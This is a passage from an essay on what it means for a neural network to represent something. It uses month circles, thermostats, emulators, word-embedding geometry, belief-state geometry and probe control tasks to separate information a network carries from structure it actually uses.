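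The disagreement between Facchin and Artiga about the photoreceptor is mostly verbal. Artiga holds that the photoreceptor does not use its structural space, but a detector can have such a space in Facchin's sense even if nothing responds to the relations among its states. The month circle is closest to a structural space, because its structure belongs to the twelve points together, and the point for March has no parts that correspond to the parts of March. Calling the circle a structural representation in this sense leaves open whether the network exploits that structure.

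### Four aspects of use and three levels

Researchers in different fields also want different things from the word "representation". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a collaboration of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish four aspects of it:

- **Information:** the state varies with some feature of the world.
- **Usefulness:** the information bears on the system's goals. A rat looking for cheese in a maze has little use for the texture of the walls, unless it wants to climb out.
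- **Usable format:** later processing could get at the information. The signals leaving the eye contain enough to identify an object, but only after a great deal of further processing.
- **Actual use:** the state has effects on what the system goes on to do.

Existing work can be sorted into three levels by what it requires of a representation. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information, so every layer of a network represents the input. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. A typical Level 2 study trains a linear probe and takes its success to show that a later layer could read the same information. At Level 3, the state must affect what the network does, which researchers usually show by intervening on it.

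Baker and colleagues insist that the later levels are not more correct than the earlier ones, because different levels suit different projects. An engineer who wants to reuse a trained network for a new task needs to know what information its layers contain in a convenient form, but not whether the network relied on that information for the old task. Someone who wants to explain an error needs to know more than what information is present. If a person puts on glasses that shift the scene sideways and then reaches to the wrong side of a cup, their visual system still carries all the information about where the cup is. Level 1 therefore gives no grounds for saying that the visual system misrepresents the cup.

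Ramsey would resist this tolerance. He thinks that a technical sense of "representation" that leaves no room for error is no longer about representation, like a "representational theory of disease" in which the representations are ordinary viruses. But the two positions are compatible in practice if researchers say which level they mean. Problems arise when someone uses evidence for one level to draw conclusions about another. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and none did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about use than their published work claims.

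Even Level 3 requires less than exploited correspondence. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke can affect how a frog catches prey without carrying information about prey, so showing that a state has effects is only a first step. Each of the twelve month points could also affect the output as a separate signal while their order had no effect. To show that a network exploits the ring, we need evidence that the relations between the points affect its output.

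They also respond to the worry that representation requires a thinker inside the head. On their account, the user of a representation is whatever receives the state and performs the task in question. It can be a whole animal, a brain area or a later layer of a network, and it need not understand anything. It can also be an outsider, such as a scientist with a probe. Much of the confusion about whether a network "has" a model comes from failing to say which of these users we mean.

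### Whether content is only a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts much of this account but doubts that it gives inner states content in any deep sense. On her view, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how. When we say that the mechanism's states stand for edges, distances or months, we add a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability we want to explain. We choose this gloss partly to suit our purposes. According to Facchin, the only correspondence that matters in Egan's account is the one between the mechanism's states and the function's inputs and outputs.

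To see the attraction of this view, suppose that a circuit adds whole numbers and starts again after twelve. We would say that it represents months if it were in a calendar and hours if it were in a clock. Yet the circuit itself would be the same in both cases, and so would our account of how it gets from 1 and 4 to 5.

Someone who follows Shea can reply that the mathematics explains why the circuit gives 5, but not why 5 is the right answer to a question about four months after January. To explain that success, we have to mention the calendar and the fact that it repeats every twelve months. Egan can agree that facts about the surroundings help explain why computing this function is useful, and still deny that they give the circuit content. The remaining dispute is whether a correspondence that explains success should be called content.

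That is a real question about minds, but it makes little difference to the study of networks. Baker and colleagues suggest that once we recognise several legitimate notions of representation, it matters less which is the real one. We can still ask whether a system has the structure a theory attributes to it. Egan and Shea could disagree about content and still agree on which experiments would show whether a network's answers depend on the order of its month points.

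### A map that nobody uses

The strongest objection to requiring use is that a good map might never guide anyone. Flint (2021) arrives at this objection in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, while looking for a physical definition of knowledge. He first considers defining knowledge as whatever leads to effective action towards a goal. To measure it, he proposes moving an agent to a new environment and seeing how much worse it does than if it had been there from the start.

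His example is a go-kart that watches the track ahead and plans its turns. If a right turn became a left turn at the last moment, the kart would take the turn badly because it had already committed to going right. A kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do no worse than usual, so it had no knowledge of the turn that could mislead it. The same is true of a kart that drives this way but records everything on a hard drive. The recording contains plenty of information about the track, but the kart doesn't act on it.

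Flint then considers a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone acts on the map or shares it. The map fails his test for knowledge, and also the condition of success relevance, because nobody's success ever depended on it. Yet we could have gone aboard and watched the crew draw it, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

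Ramsey has the opposite intuition about a similar case. If driftwood on an uninhabited beach happens to lie in the shape of a route to a nearby lake, he says, it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. The crew's map differs from the driftwood in its history, because they drew it by looking at the coast and presumably meant it for sailors. It also differs in how people would use it, since any sailor who found it would know how to read it.

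A defender of the use condition can build on this second difference and require only that a system be disposed to use the structure, even if it never does. A fire-escape plan on a hotel door is still a plan if there is never a fire. Charlie Steiner makes a similar suggestion in a comment on Flint's post. He thinks we count the ship's map as knowledge even before we see anyone read it, because we expect people to be able to read maps.

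The difficulty is that dispositions are easy to have. A walker who took the driftwood for a map would also reach the lake, and an engineer could read the go-kart's hard drive. If any possible reader will do, every structure that a probe can find is a representation. It is therefore sensible to count only readers that the system already has. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. In a network, the readers are the later layers as they are after training.

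A network can use a structure even if the structure doesn't affect the output on every input, or on any input researchers try. It is enough that some later component would respond to the structure's relations on the right input, and that the network would then do better because those relations match the target's. This makes negative results harder to interpret. If scrambling GPT-2's month circle didn't change its answers to calendar questions, the model might still use the circle when continuing a story that runs from spring to autumn.

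The restriction also excludes structure that may become useful later. Baker and colleagues describe someone who memorises a phrase in a foreign language by its sound alone. The phrase begins to guide what they say and understand only after they learn the language. Similarly, a network in training may contain a ring of months before any later layer can read it. At that stage the ring is usable but not exploited, and further training could lead later layers to exploit it without altering the ring.

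## Manipulable models: structure a system can operate on

A thermostat turns the heating on when its sensor falls to 20 degrees and off when it reaches 21. It relies on a correspondence between the sensor's state and the room's temperature to keep the room comfortable. Engineers and programmers have argued at length online about whether it also contains a model of the room, and much of their disagreement is about what to call a model.

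### The thermostat dispute

Those who deny that a thermostat contains a model start from how control engineers use the word. Some controllers contain a component that computes roughly the same outputs from the same inputs as the process under control, and engineers call that component the model. Its signals relate to each other as the corresponding quantities outside the controller do. A thermostat has a sensor, a switch and two thresholds, but no such component. Nothing in it stands for the sunshine coming through the window or predicts the temperature an hour from now. If a candle keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the room, the thermostat will hold the sensor at 20 to 21 degrees and the room at 15 to 16. The engineer who designed the thermostat needed a model of how rooms heat up, but did not have to build one into the device. Conant and Ashby's theorem does not support the opposing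 view, because almost any mapping qualifies as a model under its definition.

One reply is that the thermostat's sensor is itself a model, because its state corresponds to the temperature. The sceptic can accept this as a trivial model with one variable. A thermometer contains the same model but controls nothing. The thermostat controls the temperature because of its switching rule, and that rule does not correspond to anything in the room.

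Another reply defines a model by mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing by looking at another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once we know Y. Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures, and the heating is on only at the lowest eight. We need 4 bits to specify the temperature, but only 3 if we know whether the heating is on, so the switch and the room share 1 bit. Defenders of this definition point out that it covers imperfect models, which requiring an exact isomorphism would exclude. They add that a plastic aeroplane makes no predictions either, and we still call it a model.

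Mutual information is very common, which makes it a weak test for representation. A puddle under a leaking roof, for example, has mutual information with the weather. The measure is also symmetric, so the objection to mere isomorphism applies to it too.

A later proposal in the same discussions separates two senses of "model". A model in the first sense is something an entity can operate on and reason about. A model in the second sense is a part of a system whose state correlates more with the system's future states than with its present ones. A globe is a model only in the first sense, because we can use it to reason about the Earth but no part of it tracks what will happen next. A circuit that measures a disturbance and computes its effect in advance is a model only in the second sense. An ordinary thermostat is not a model in the first sense, and is a model in the second only if some part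 of its state happens to correlate with later temperatures.

Suppose a more elaborate thermostat has a camera and a large computer, and has learned to predict the next temperature from past temperatures, heater settings and video. It might predict a warmer room whenever cocktail glasses appear, because a party is about to start. This thermostat has a model in the second sense. If it can also run the prediction for several heater settings and choose the best, it has a model in the first sense too. A manipulable model is a model in the first sense that the system itself operates.

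### Reasoning with a stand-in

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave an early account of models that a system can operate on. He divided prediction into three steps. We translate an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, derive further symbols by reasoning, and translate these back into events. An engineer can thus work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building and testing several bridges.

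Craik thought that machines could go through the same steps. His example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a device made of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies, so that its output at time t has the form

h(t) = A₁ cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

and closely follows the height of the tide. Someone sets the machine for a particular harbour, lets it run, and reads off a height that the sea has not yet reached.

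Craik defines a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He values models because they let us try out alternatives cheaply, as the designers of the liner *Queen Mary* did with a small ship in a tank. Thobani's bicycle spring would count as a model of the ground under Craik's definition, but it can't be used to try out alternatives. Craik suggests that a brain containing a "small-scale model" of the world and of the animal's own possible actions could compare several actions before taking any.

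Later philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, a term from Swoyer's *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991). It means reasoning directly about a representation to draw conclusions about what it depicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) makes it a condition on any account of how scientific models represent. We can reason this way only after we set up a correspondence between the representation and what it depicts. Suppose we agree that a salt shaker stands for Madagascar. We can learn nothing about Madagascar from the salt shaker alone. If we also agree that the pepper mill stands for Mozambique and that right means east, we can put the salt shaker to the right of the pepper mill and read off that Madagascar is east of Mozambique.

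In these examples a person does the reasoning, but the philosopher Rick Grush describes a mechanism in which the brain does it. By some estimates, feedback from a moving arm takes 200 to 500 milliseconds to reach the brain and have an effect, yet people correct fast reaching movements within the first 70 milliseconds. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) explains these early corrections with an emulator, a circuit that receives a copy of each command sent to the muscles and predicts the resulting feedback. The brain can then respond to the prediction before the real feedback arrives.

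Grush borrows the details from the Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements. At each moment the filter predicts the new state from its previous estimate and the latest command. It then corrects the prediction in the light of the sensor. In the simplest case, where the sensor measures the state directly, the new estimate is

p + K(s − p),

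where p is the prediction, s is the sensor's reading and K is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how far the sensor can be trusted. If the emulator predicts an elbow angle of 30 degrees, the sensor reports 34 and K is 0.25, the estimate is 31. When K is 1, the estimate is whatever the sensor reports, and the prediction makes no difference. When K is 0, the emulator ignores the sensor and runs on its own dynamics and the copied commands. Grush thinks that we imagine a movement by running the emulator off-line in this way, without moving.

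An emulator could work in two ways. It could be a lookup table, which stores past commands with their results and returns the closest match, or what Grush calls an articulated model, which has a component for each important variable of the arm. In an articulated model, one group of neurons would stand for the elbow angle and another for the arm's angular inertia, and the first would affect the second as the real angle affects the real inertia. Grush assumes something like an articulated model, but says either would do for coping with delay. Calvo Garzón (2004) objects that the choice is crucial to whether this is a theory of representation at all. The two can give the same predictions, but only the articulated model has parts that correspond to parts of the arm.

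### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith drew a related contrast in 1993. What a neural network has learned, they wrote, may be "knowledge in the system" without yet being "knowledge to the system" (quoted in Dennett 1993, *Learning & Labeling*). Training stores everything the network learns about a subject in one set of connections, so the network performs well but can't use one aspect of what it has learned without the rest. Dennett compares this to a newly hatched cuckoo that pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The behaviour makes evolutionary sense, but the cuckoo can't use that fact for anything else.

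Drawing on evidence from children, Karmiloff-Smith proposes in *Beyond modularity* that development continues after a child has mastered a task, as information already in the child's mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge that the child can use. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, illustrates this with an imaginary girl called Paloma. At first, Paloma can draw a person only by following a fixed routine. Later, when someone asks her for "a man that does not exist", she leaves out a leg, and later still she swaps an arm and a leg. On Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's account, her mind has turned the routine into a new representation with separate parts.

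Abrahamsen argues instead that Paloma had concepts of arms and legs all along, and gained processes that use those concepts to find and rearrange the parts of the routine. Carassa and Tirassa likewise argue that Karmiloff-Smith's theory concerns how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. We can't tell from the drawings alone which explanation is right. Similarly, if a neural network becomes able to manipulate a circle of months during training, we can't tell from that ability alone whether the circle changed or a later layer learned to operate on a circle that was already there.

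### Four criteria and the evidence for each

Writers on models often run together four abilities.

A structure may run independently of current input. We can test this by cutting off or freezing the input and checking whether the structure still passes through the states that the target would. A language model always has a prompt, so the nearest equivalent would be to find a sequence of states for months that neither the question nor the answer mentions, such as February, March and April on the way from January to May. We would also need to show that interrupting the sequence changes the answer.

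A manipulable model may accept hypothetical inputs. To test this, we supply a condition that does not hold, such as a command that an arm never carries out, and compare the result with what happens when the condition does hold. A stricter test also requires the system to keep the supposed situation separate from the real one, as a chess player might by using one board for the current game and another for trying out moves. For a language model, passing the first test means little by itself, because most prompts describe situations that are not present.

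To transform the structure by a general operation, a network must apply the same procedure to every element. Correct answers on combinations absent from training are good evidence that it does, but a shortcut could also produce them. A better test is to find the component that carries out the operation, alter it, and see whether all the answers change as expected.

The last ability is reuse across tasks. To establish it, we have to intervene on the structure once and see the answers to two tasks change as predicted. Good performance on both tasks is not enough, since a network might have a separate copy of the structure for each. Reuse also comes in degrees. Dennett notes that a trained pianist will probably play organ pedals better than a beginner, despite having practised only with their hands.

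These abilities do not always occur together. A body clock runs without daylight but accepts no hypothetical inputs. Grush's lookup table accepts hypothetical commands and can run off-line, but has no general operation. A temperature signal that controls both a heater and a fan serves two tasks but has none of the other abilities. To count as a manipulable model, a structure needs only to be able to run apart from current input or undergo a transformation. A model that also accepts hypothetical inputs and serves several tasks is more useful.

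### Four systems with the same circle

Suppose four systems each contain twelve points on a circle of radius 1. January is at 30 degrees, February at 60, and so on to December at 360.

- The *idle system* never reads the circle. It uses a separate list of words to say which month comes four months after a given month.
- The *lookup system* answers the same question by going to the month's point and reading out the answer stored there. The point for January leads to "May".
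- The *distance system* says how far apart two months are, going the shorter way round the year. It measures the straight-line distance between their points, which for months k apart is 2 sin(15k°). Neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months are 2 apart.
- The *rotating system* takes any point and any whole number n, rotates the point by 30n degrees, and names the month where it lands. It can also rotate the result again. Some trained networks seem to do something similar.

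A probe would find the same circle in all four systems. If we move every point to the centre of the circle, the idle system performs as before and the other three fail. This shows that the idle system does not use the circle, but not how the others use it.

Activation patching is a more popular experiment. If we replace the point for March with the point for June and ask for the month four months later, the rotating system answers October instead of July. The lookup system does too, because October is the answer stored at June's point. An answer that shifts by the right number of months therefore doesn't rule out a lookup table.

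To tell these two systems apart, we have to rearrange the points while keeping each one paired with its month. Suppose we swap April and October on the circle and adjust the components that write and read the points to match. The lookup system is unaffected, since April's point still leads to "August". The distance system now measures 1.93 between March and April and outputs a gap of five months. The rotating system moves one step from March and lands on October.

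If we turn the circle over so that the months run the other way, all the distances stay the same, and the distance system makes no mistakes. But the rotating system now goes backwards, and gives September as four months after January.

The lookup system gives the right answers however we arrange the months on the twelve positions, as long as the pairings stay intact. The distance system gives the right answers only under the 24 arrangements that keep neighbouring months together, and the rotating system only under the 12 of those that also keep the original direction. The more of the structure a system uses, the fewer rearrangements leave its answers correct.

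| System | Exploits the structure | Runs apart from input | Accepts hypothetical inputs | General transformation | Reuse across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No | No | Not through the circle | No | No |
| Lookup | No | No | Yes, for stored months | No | No |
| Distance | Yes | No | Yes, for any pair | No, it only measures | No |
| Rotating | Yes | Yes, by repeating a step | Yes, for any month and n | Yes | Not as described |

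None of the four keeps a separate record of the real month, so none passes the stricter test for hypothetical inputs. The rotating system would meet the reuse criterion if it also used its circle for another task, such as finding the number of steps from one month to another.

A larger lookup table, with 144 entries to cover twelve months and values of n from 1 to 12, could match the rotating system on every ordinary question. We could still tell the two apart by changing them. Doubling the angle of each step in the rotating system would turn every answer for n months into the answer for 2n, whereas changing one entry in the table would change one answer. We could also start from a point halfway between March and April. Four steps later, the rotating system would be halfway between July and August, but the table could only return a stored answer or none.

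These experiments are easy because we built the systems. In a trained network, keeping the pairings intact is hard, and training new layers to read the moved points might create the ability we were testing for, so researchers usually have to look for the operation itself.

### Perception, degree and the inner user

These criteria would be too narrow as a definition of representation, because they would exclude much of what scientists call by that name. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges, and later cells use the arrangement of the edges to recognise a shape, but they need not rotate an edge or run it forward in time. The responses to edges can also be wrong, as when a shadow looks like the edge of a step, and the possibility of error is one of the usual marks of representation.

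Some philosophers would welcome the exclusion. They say we don't need a stand-in for a step that is in front of us. In earlier work, Grush reserved "representation" for states used off-line, and called states that only track something present "presentations". But we don't have to settle how to use the word. The edge cells may exploit a correspondence, and so represent edges by Shea's standard, without being a manipulable model. The notion of a manipulable model also doesn't exclude all perception. Grush argues that the brain uses its emulators on-line too, to predict sensory input and to interpret it. If he is right, the model that lets us imagine a movement also helps us perceive one.

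A second worry is that manipulation is only a complicated form of causal sensitivity. The part of the rotating system that turns the points is one more component responding to the relations among the vehicles, so using a structure and manipulating it would differ only in degree. Abrahamsen's explanation of Paloma's drawings supports this, since she holds that the only change is in which processes act on the old representations.

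This is largely right, since every manipulation involves causal sensitivity, and a real network might rotate its points accurately for small values of n and badly for large ones. But measuring and transforming still differ in structure. The distance system turns two points into a number, which it can't use as a new point on the circle. The rotating system turns a point into another point on the same circle, so it can apply the operation again, and a rotation by m steps followed by one of n steps is a rotation by m + n. This lets it answer questions it wasn't prepared for. If we allow n to go up to 120, the table needs 1,440 entries, while the rotating system needs nothing new. Even where the difference is one of degree, we can measure it by testing how far the operation works beyond the training cases.

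Words such as "try out" again raise the worry about a thinker inside the head who uses the model. Baker and colleagues' reply still works, since the user can be whatever receives the state. In Grush's theory, the user is the arm's control circuit, which receives a predicted signal and adjusts its next command. Choosing among alternatives can be just as mechanical. The elaborate thermostat would only need to predict the temperature for each heater setting and keep the setting whose prediction was closest to the target.

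The rotating system can work out which month comes four months after January without being able to reflect on months. Dennett would ask for more before crediting a system with concepts. He thinks a polar bear, though it copes expertly with snow, can't consider snow in general because it lacks a language whose words it could store and examine. That may be a good account of human thought, but it is too demanding as a test for a manipulable model.

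Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a neural network, not the human inquirer, uses the representations it learns. Scientists who rely on its predictions usually draw conclusions from its output without reasoning about its internal structure. He adds that probes and activation patching aim to show that a network uses certain information, but showing this does not by itself give people a model they can reason with. A network could therefore have a manipulable model of the calendar that no researcher knows how to operate. Conversely, a researcher could use the idle system's circle to answer calendar questions, even though the system itself answers them from its list.

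## Geometry inherited from the training data

A model can acquire a circle of months just by learning which words tend to occur near each other, without ever having to answer a question about the calendar. Training can therefore produce a circle that nothing reads, like the one in the idle system. Such a circle is an example of training geometry, an arrangement in activation space explained by the statistics of the training data or the learning process, whether or not the network uses it.

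### From word counts to a circle

The simplest models that do this are static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context. Algorithms such as word2vec learn these lists only from how often pairs of words occur close together. Karkada and colleagues, whose paper appeared in February 2026, measure this for any two words i and j by

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

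Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. M is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 when they do so twice as often. Word2vec in effect places the words so that the dot product of any two lists comes as close as possible to M for those words. (To get a dot product, we multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results.)

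Suppose the only words are the names of the four seasons, and each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0 to its neighbours and −1 to its opposite:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Autumn | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Winter | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

We need four points whose dot products are the entries in this table. Put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The dot product of spring and summer is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Spring and autumn give −1, and each season with itself gives 1. The other pairs work the same way, so the points reproduce the table exactly. They also lie on a circle in the order of the year, although the table contains only similarities between pairs.

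We could have computed these points from the table's eigenvectors instead of guessing them. An eigenvector here is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that changes only in scale when we multiply it by the table. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector because multiplying it by the table gives (2, 0, −2, 0). The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector. These two patterns are the first and second coordinates of our four points, and also the values of a cosine and a sine at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

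Karkada and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words around a cycle. Their main assumption, which they call translation symmetry, is that M depends only on the interval between two words, so that January and February have the same value as November and December. The eigenvectors are then Fourier modes, which are waves that go round the cycle a whole number of times. The nth mode gives month m the two coordinates

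aₙ cos(2πnm/12) and aₙ sin(2πnm/12),

where the size aₙ depends on the word counts. When n = 1, the twelve points form a circle.

The higher modes also explain why the month circle in real models bends into a saddle, like a crisp. In the seasons example, if similarity were 0.3 between neighbours and −0.2 between opposites, two coordinates would no longer be enough. Once we subtract the average of the four points, as principal component analysis does, spring and autumn would sit 0.22 above the plane of the circle and summer and winter 0.22 below it.

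Translation symmetry does not guarantee a visible circle. If every season were equally similar to every other, the table would still have the symmetry, but the points would be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, in no particular order. The circle stands out when words occur together less often as the interval between them grows, because the wave that completes one cycle is then the largest. Karkada and colleagues found that the counts for months and for historical years fall roughly exponentially with the interval.

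### Tests on text and on language models

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words. As predicted, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020, which don't repeat, formed an open curve. The curve had kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that those years don't fit the pattern of the others. Activations in Gemma 2 2B had much the same shapes.

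The predictions involved some fitting. Karkada and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia how quickly the counts fall off, then derived the shape of the curve. For a similar test on the names of US states, they chose two parameters by eye and left out Gemma's leading pattern because it tracked whether a state's name had two tokens. The theorems cover only word embeddings, so finding the same shapes in Gemma's activations is good evidence, but not proof, that the same statistics are at work there.

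In their most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that seems to matter most, which is how often the months occur together. They set every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance, then recomputed the word embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table rather than the text and did not retrain a language model.

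They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. An embedding with only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words can keep only the strongest patterns in the table. The seasonal pattern is strong, and blanking 144 of the table's 625 million entries hardly disturbs it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

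This makes it much harder to argue that a month circle must come from practice at calendar questions. But the experiment changed the data, not the activations of a working network, so it provides evidence about how the circle forms without showing what effects the circle has.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theorem to other symmetries. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the shifts that move every month forward by the same number of months. If the word counts stay the same under all the operations in a group, the group fixes the form of the embedding's coordinates, just as shifts around the year fix the waves. The counts determine only the size of each part. Mathematicians call these forms "irreducible representations", but "representation" here does not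 mean that one thing stands for another.

One test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetry operations are transposing all the chords by the same amount and turning them upside down, which swaps major and minor. The counts respect this symmetry fairly well. Averaging the table entries that the symmetry treats as equal accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor, in the order of the circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

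The other new test built on Berdnikov and Liokumovich's finding that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on something like a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that the activations should also contain finer patterns, the sphere's equivalent of the higher-frequency waves around a circle, and found them in the predicted order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the objects matched their true positions with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the names were shuffled.

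The link back to text is weaker for the stars. Storan and colleagues built embeddings from four astronomy books and got a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. They had picked the four out of 24 because stars that are close in the sky tended to occur together in them, so some match was likely. A 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia showed no such tendency. The result therefore shows that some text contains a map of the sky, but not that Mistral Large 2 got its map from such text. The check for symmetry in that model also used its own activations, because nobody outside the company can count the words it was trained on. A more direct test would train similar models with and without such books.

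### Geometry that prediction requires

Geometry may also come from sources other than word counts. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started from what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, then looked for it in small versions of the transformer networks behind current language models.

They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. Its three hidden states are being about to emit the 0, the 1 or the random digit. An observer who starts reading somewhere in the middle can't see the state but can give each one a probability, and these three probabilities are the observer's belief state. If the belief state is η, a list of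 probabilities, then after the symbol x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer begins by assigning each state a probability of one third. After reading 0 and then 1, they can be certain that the random digit comes next. After reading 1 and then 0, they think the process is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. In both cases the next symbol is as likely to be 0 as 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two cases alike could still predict the next symbol as well as possible, but would do worse on the one after it.

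Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear function from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared in the fitted points, including when they fitted the function on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the random starting weights.

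A second process shows that counting pairs can't be the whole explanation. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. No symbol is correlated with any other single symbol, so a table of pair counts would provide no basis for an embedding. Yet the distances between points fitted to the transformer's activations closely followed the distances between the 36 possible belief states, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.95. Distances between next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. No single layer contained this structure, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all the layers to find it.

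Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the network, and they say they did not directly test whether it uses the belief states to carry out Bayesian updates. An optimal predictor needs the information in those states, but it doesn't need the information in this layout. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second process perfectly although its belief states are not linearly represented.

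Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did intervene in a later study, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. These processes are unlikely to have appeared in the training data, so the language models had to infer the statistics from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

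Balcells and colleagues also fitted a linear function in the other direction, from belief states to activations, and used it to insert a different belief state at the last ten positions of the prompt. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the model's prediction moved close to the one the inserted belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not bring the prediction any closer to that target, so disturbing the activations was not enough to produce the effect.

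This is good evidence that the models use something in the activations that the probe picked out, but they may use less than the belief state. The probabilities of the next symbol are a linear function of the belief state, so inserting a belief state also inserts a next-symbol prediction, which could explain the entire effect. Balcells and colleagues tried edits that leave the next-symbol probabilities unchanged. Probes on later layers could detect the change, but whether it affects later predictions remains unresolved.

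The evidence is weaker where nobody knows the right belief states in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for triangles and similar shapes, using autoencoders that break activations down into many separate features. Pushing the activations towards the corners of eight candidate shapes affected the text somewhat in every case, but the scores for most of them overlapped with those for dummy shapes. Only one candidate had independent support. The path of the push also matters, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that moving in a straight line missed the intended predictions by more than following the curve of the activations did.

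### What a successful probe establishes

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from the activations of language models. This doesn't establish that the models had built maps and timelines to reason with, because the geometry may already be present in the text they were trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark cite Louwerse and Benesh (2012), who reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth.

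Karkada and colleagues later showed that a probe for dates works on static word embeddings too. They took the embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020, fitted a linear probe on 60 of them and tested it on the others. The probe recovered the year from a moderate number of principal components, as the theory predicts. When the number of components reached 60, the number of training years, the probe fitted its training data almost perfectly and its errors on the other years rose sharply.

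Even success on new examples may owe something to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed thinking of a probe not as a thermometer but as a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. To measure the skill, they give the probe a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the difference

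accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that gets 97 per cent of parts of speech right and 92 per cent of random labels right has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is little evidence of what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts this to geography by shuffling the correct coordinates ten times and comparing a probe's error on the real coordinates with its error on the shuffled ones. If the probe misplaces cities by 500 kilometres on average, and by 2,500 kilometres when fitted to shuffled coordinates, the error reduction is 1 − 500/2,500 = 0.8, or 80%.

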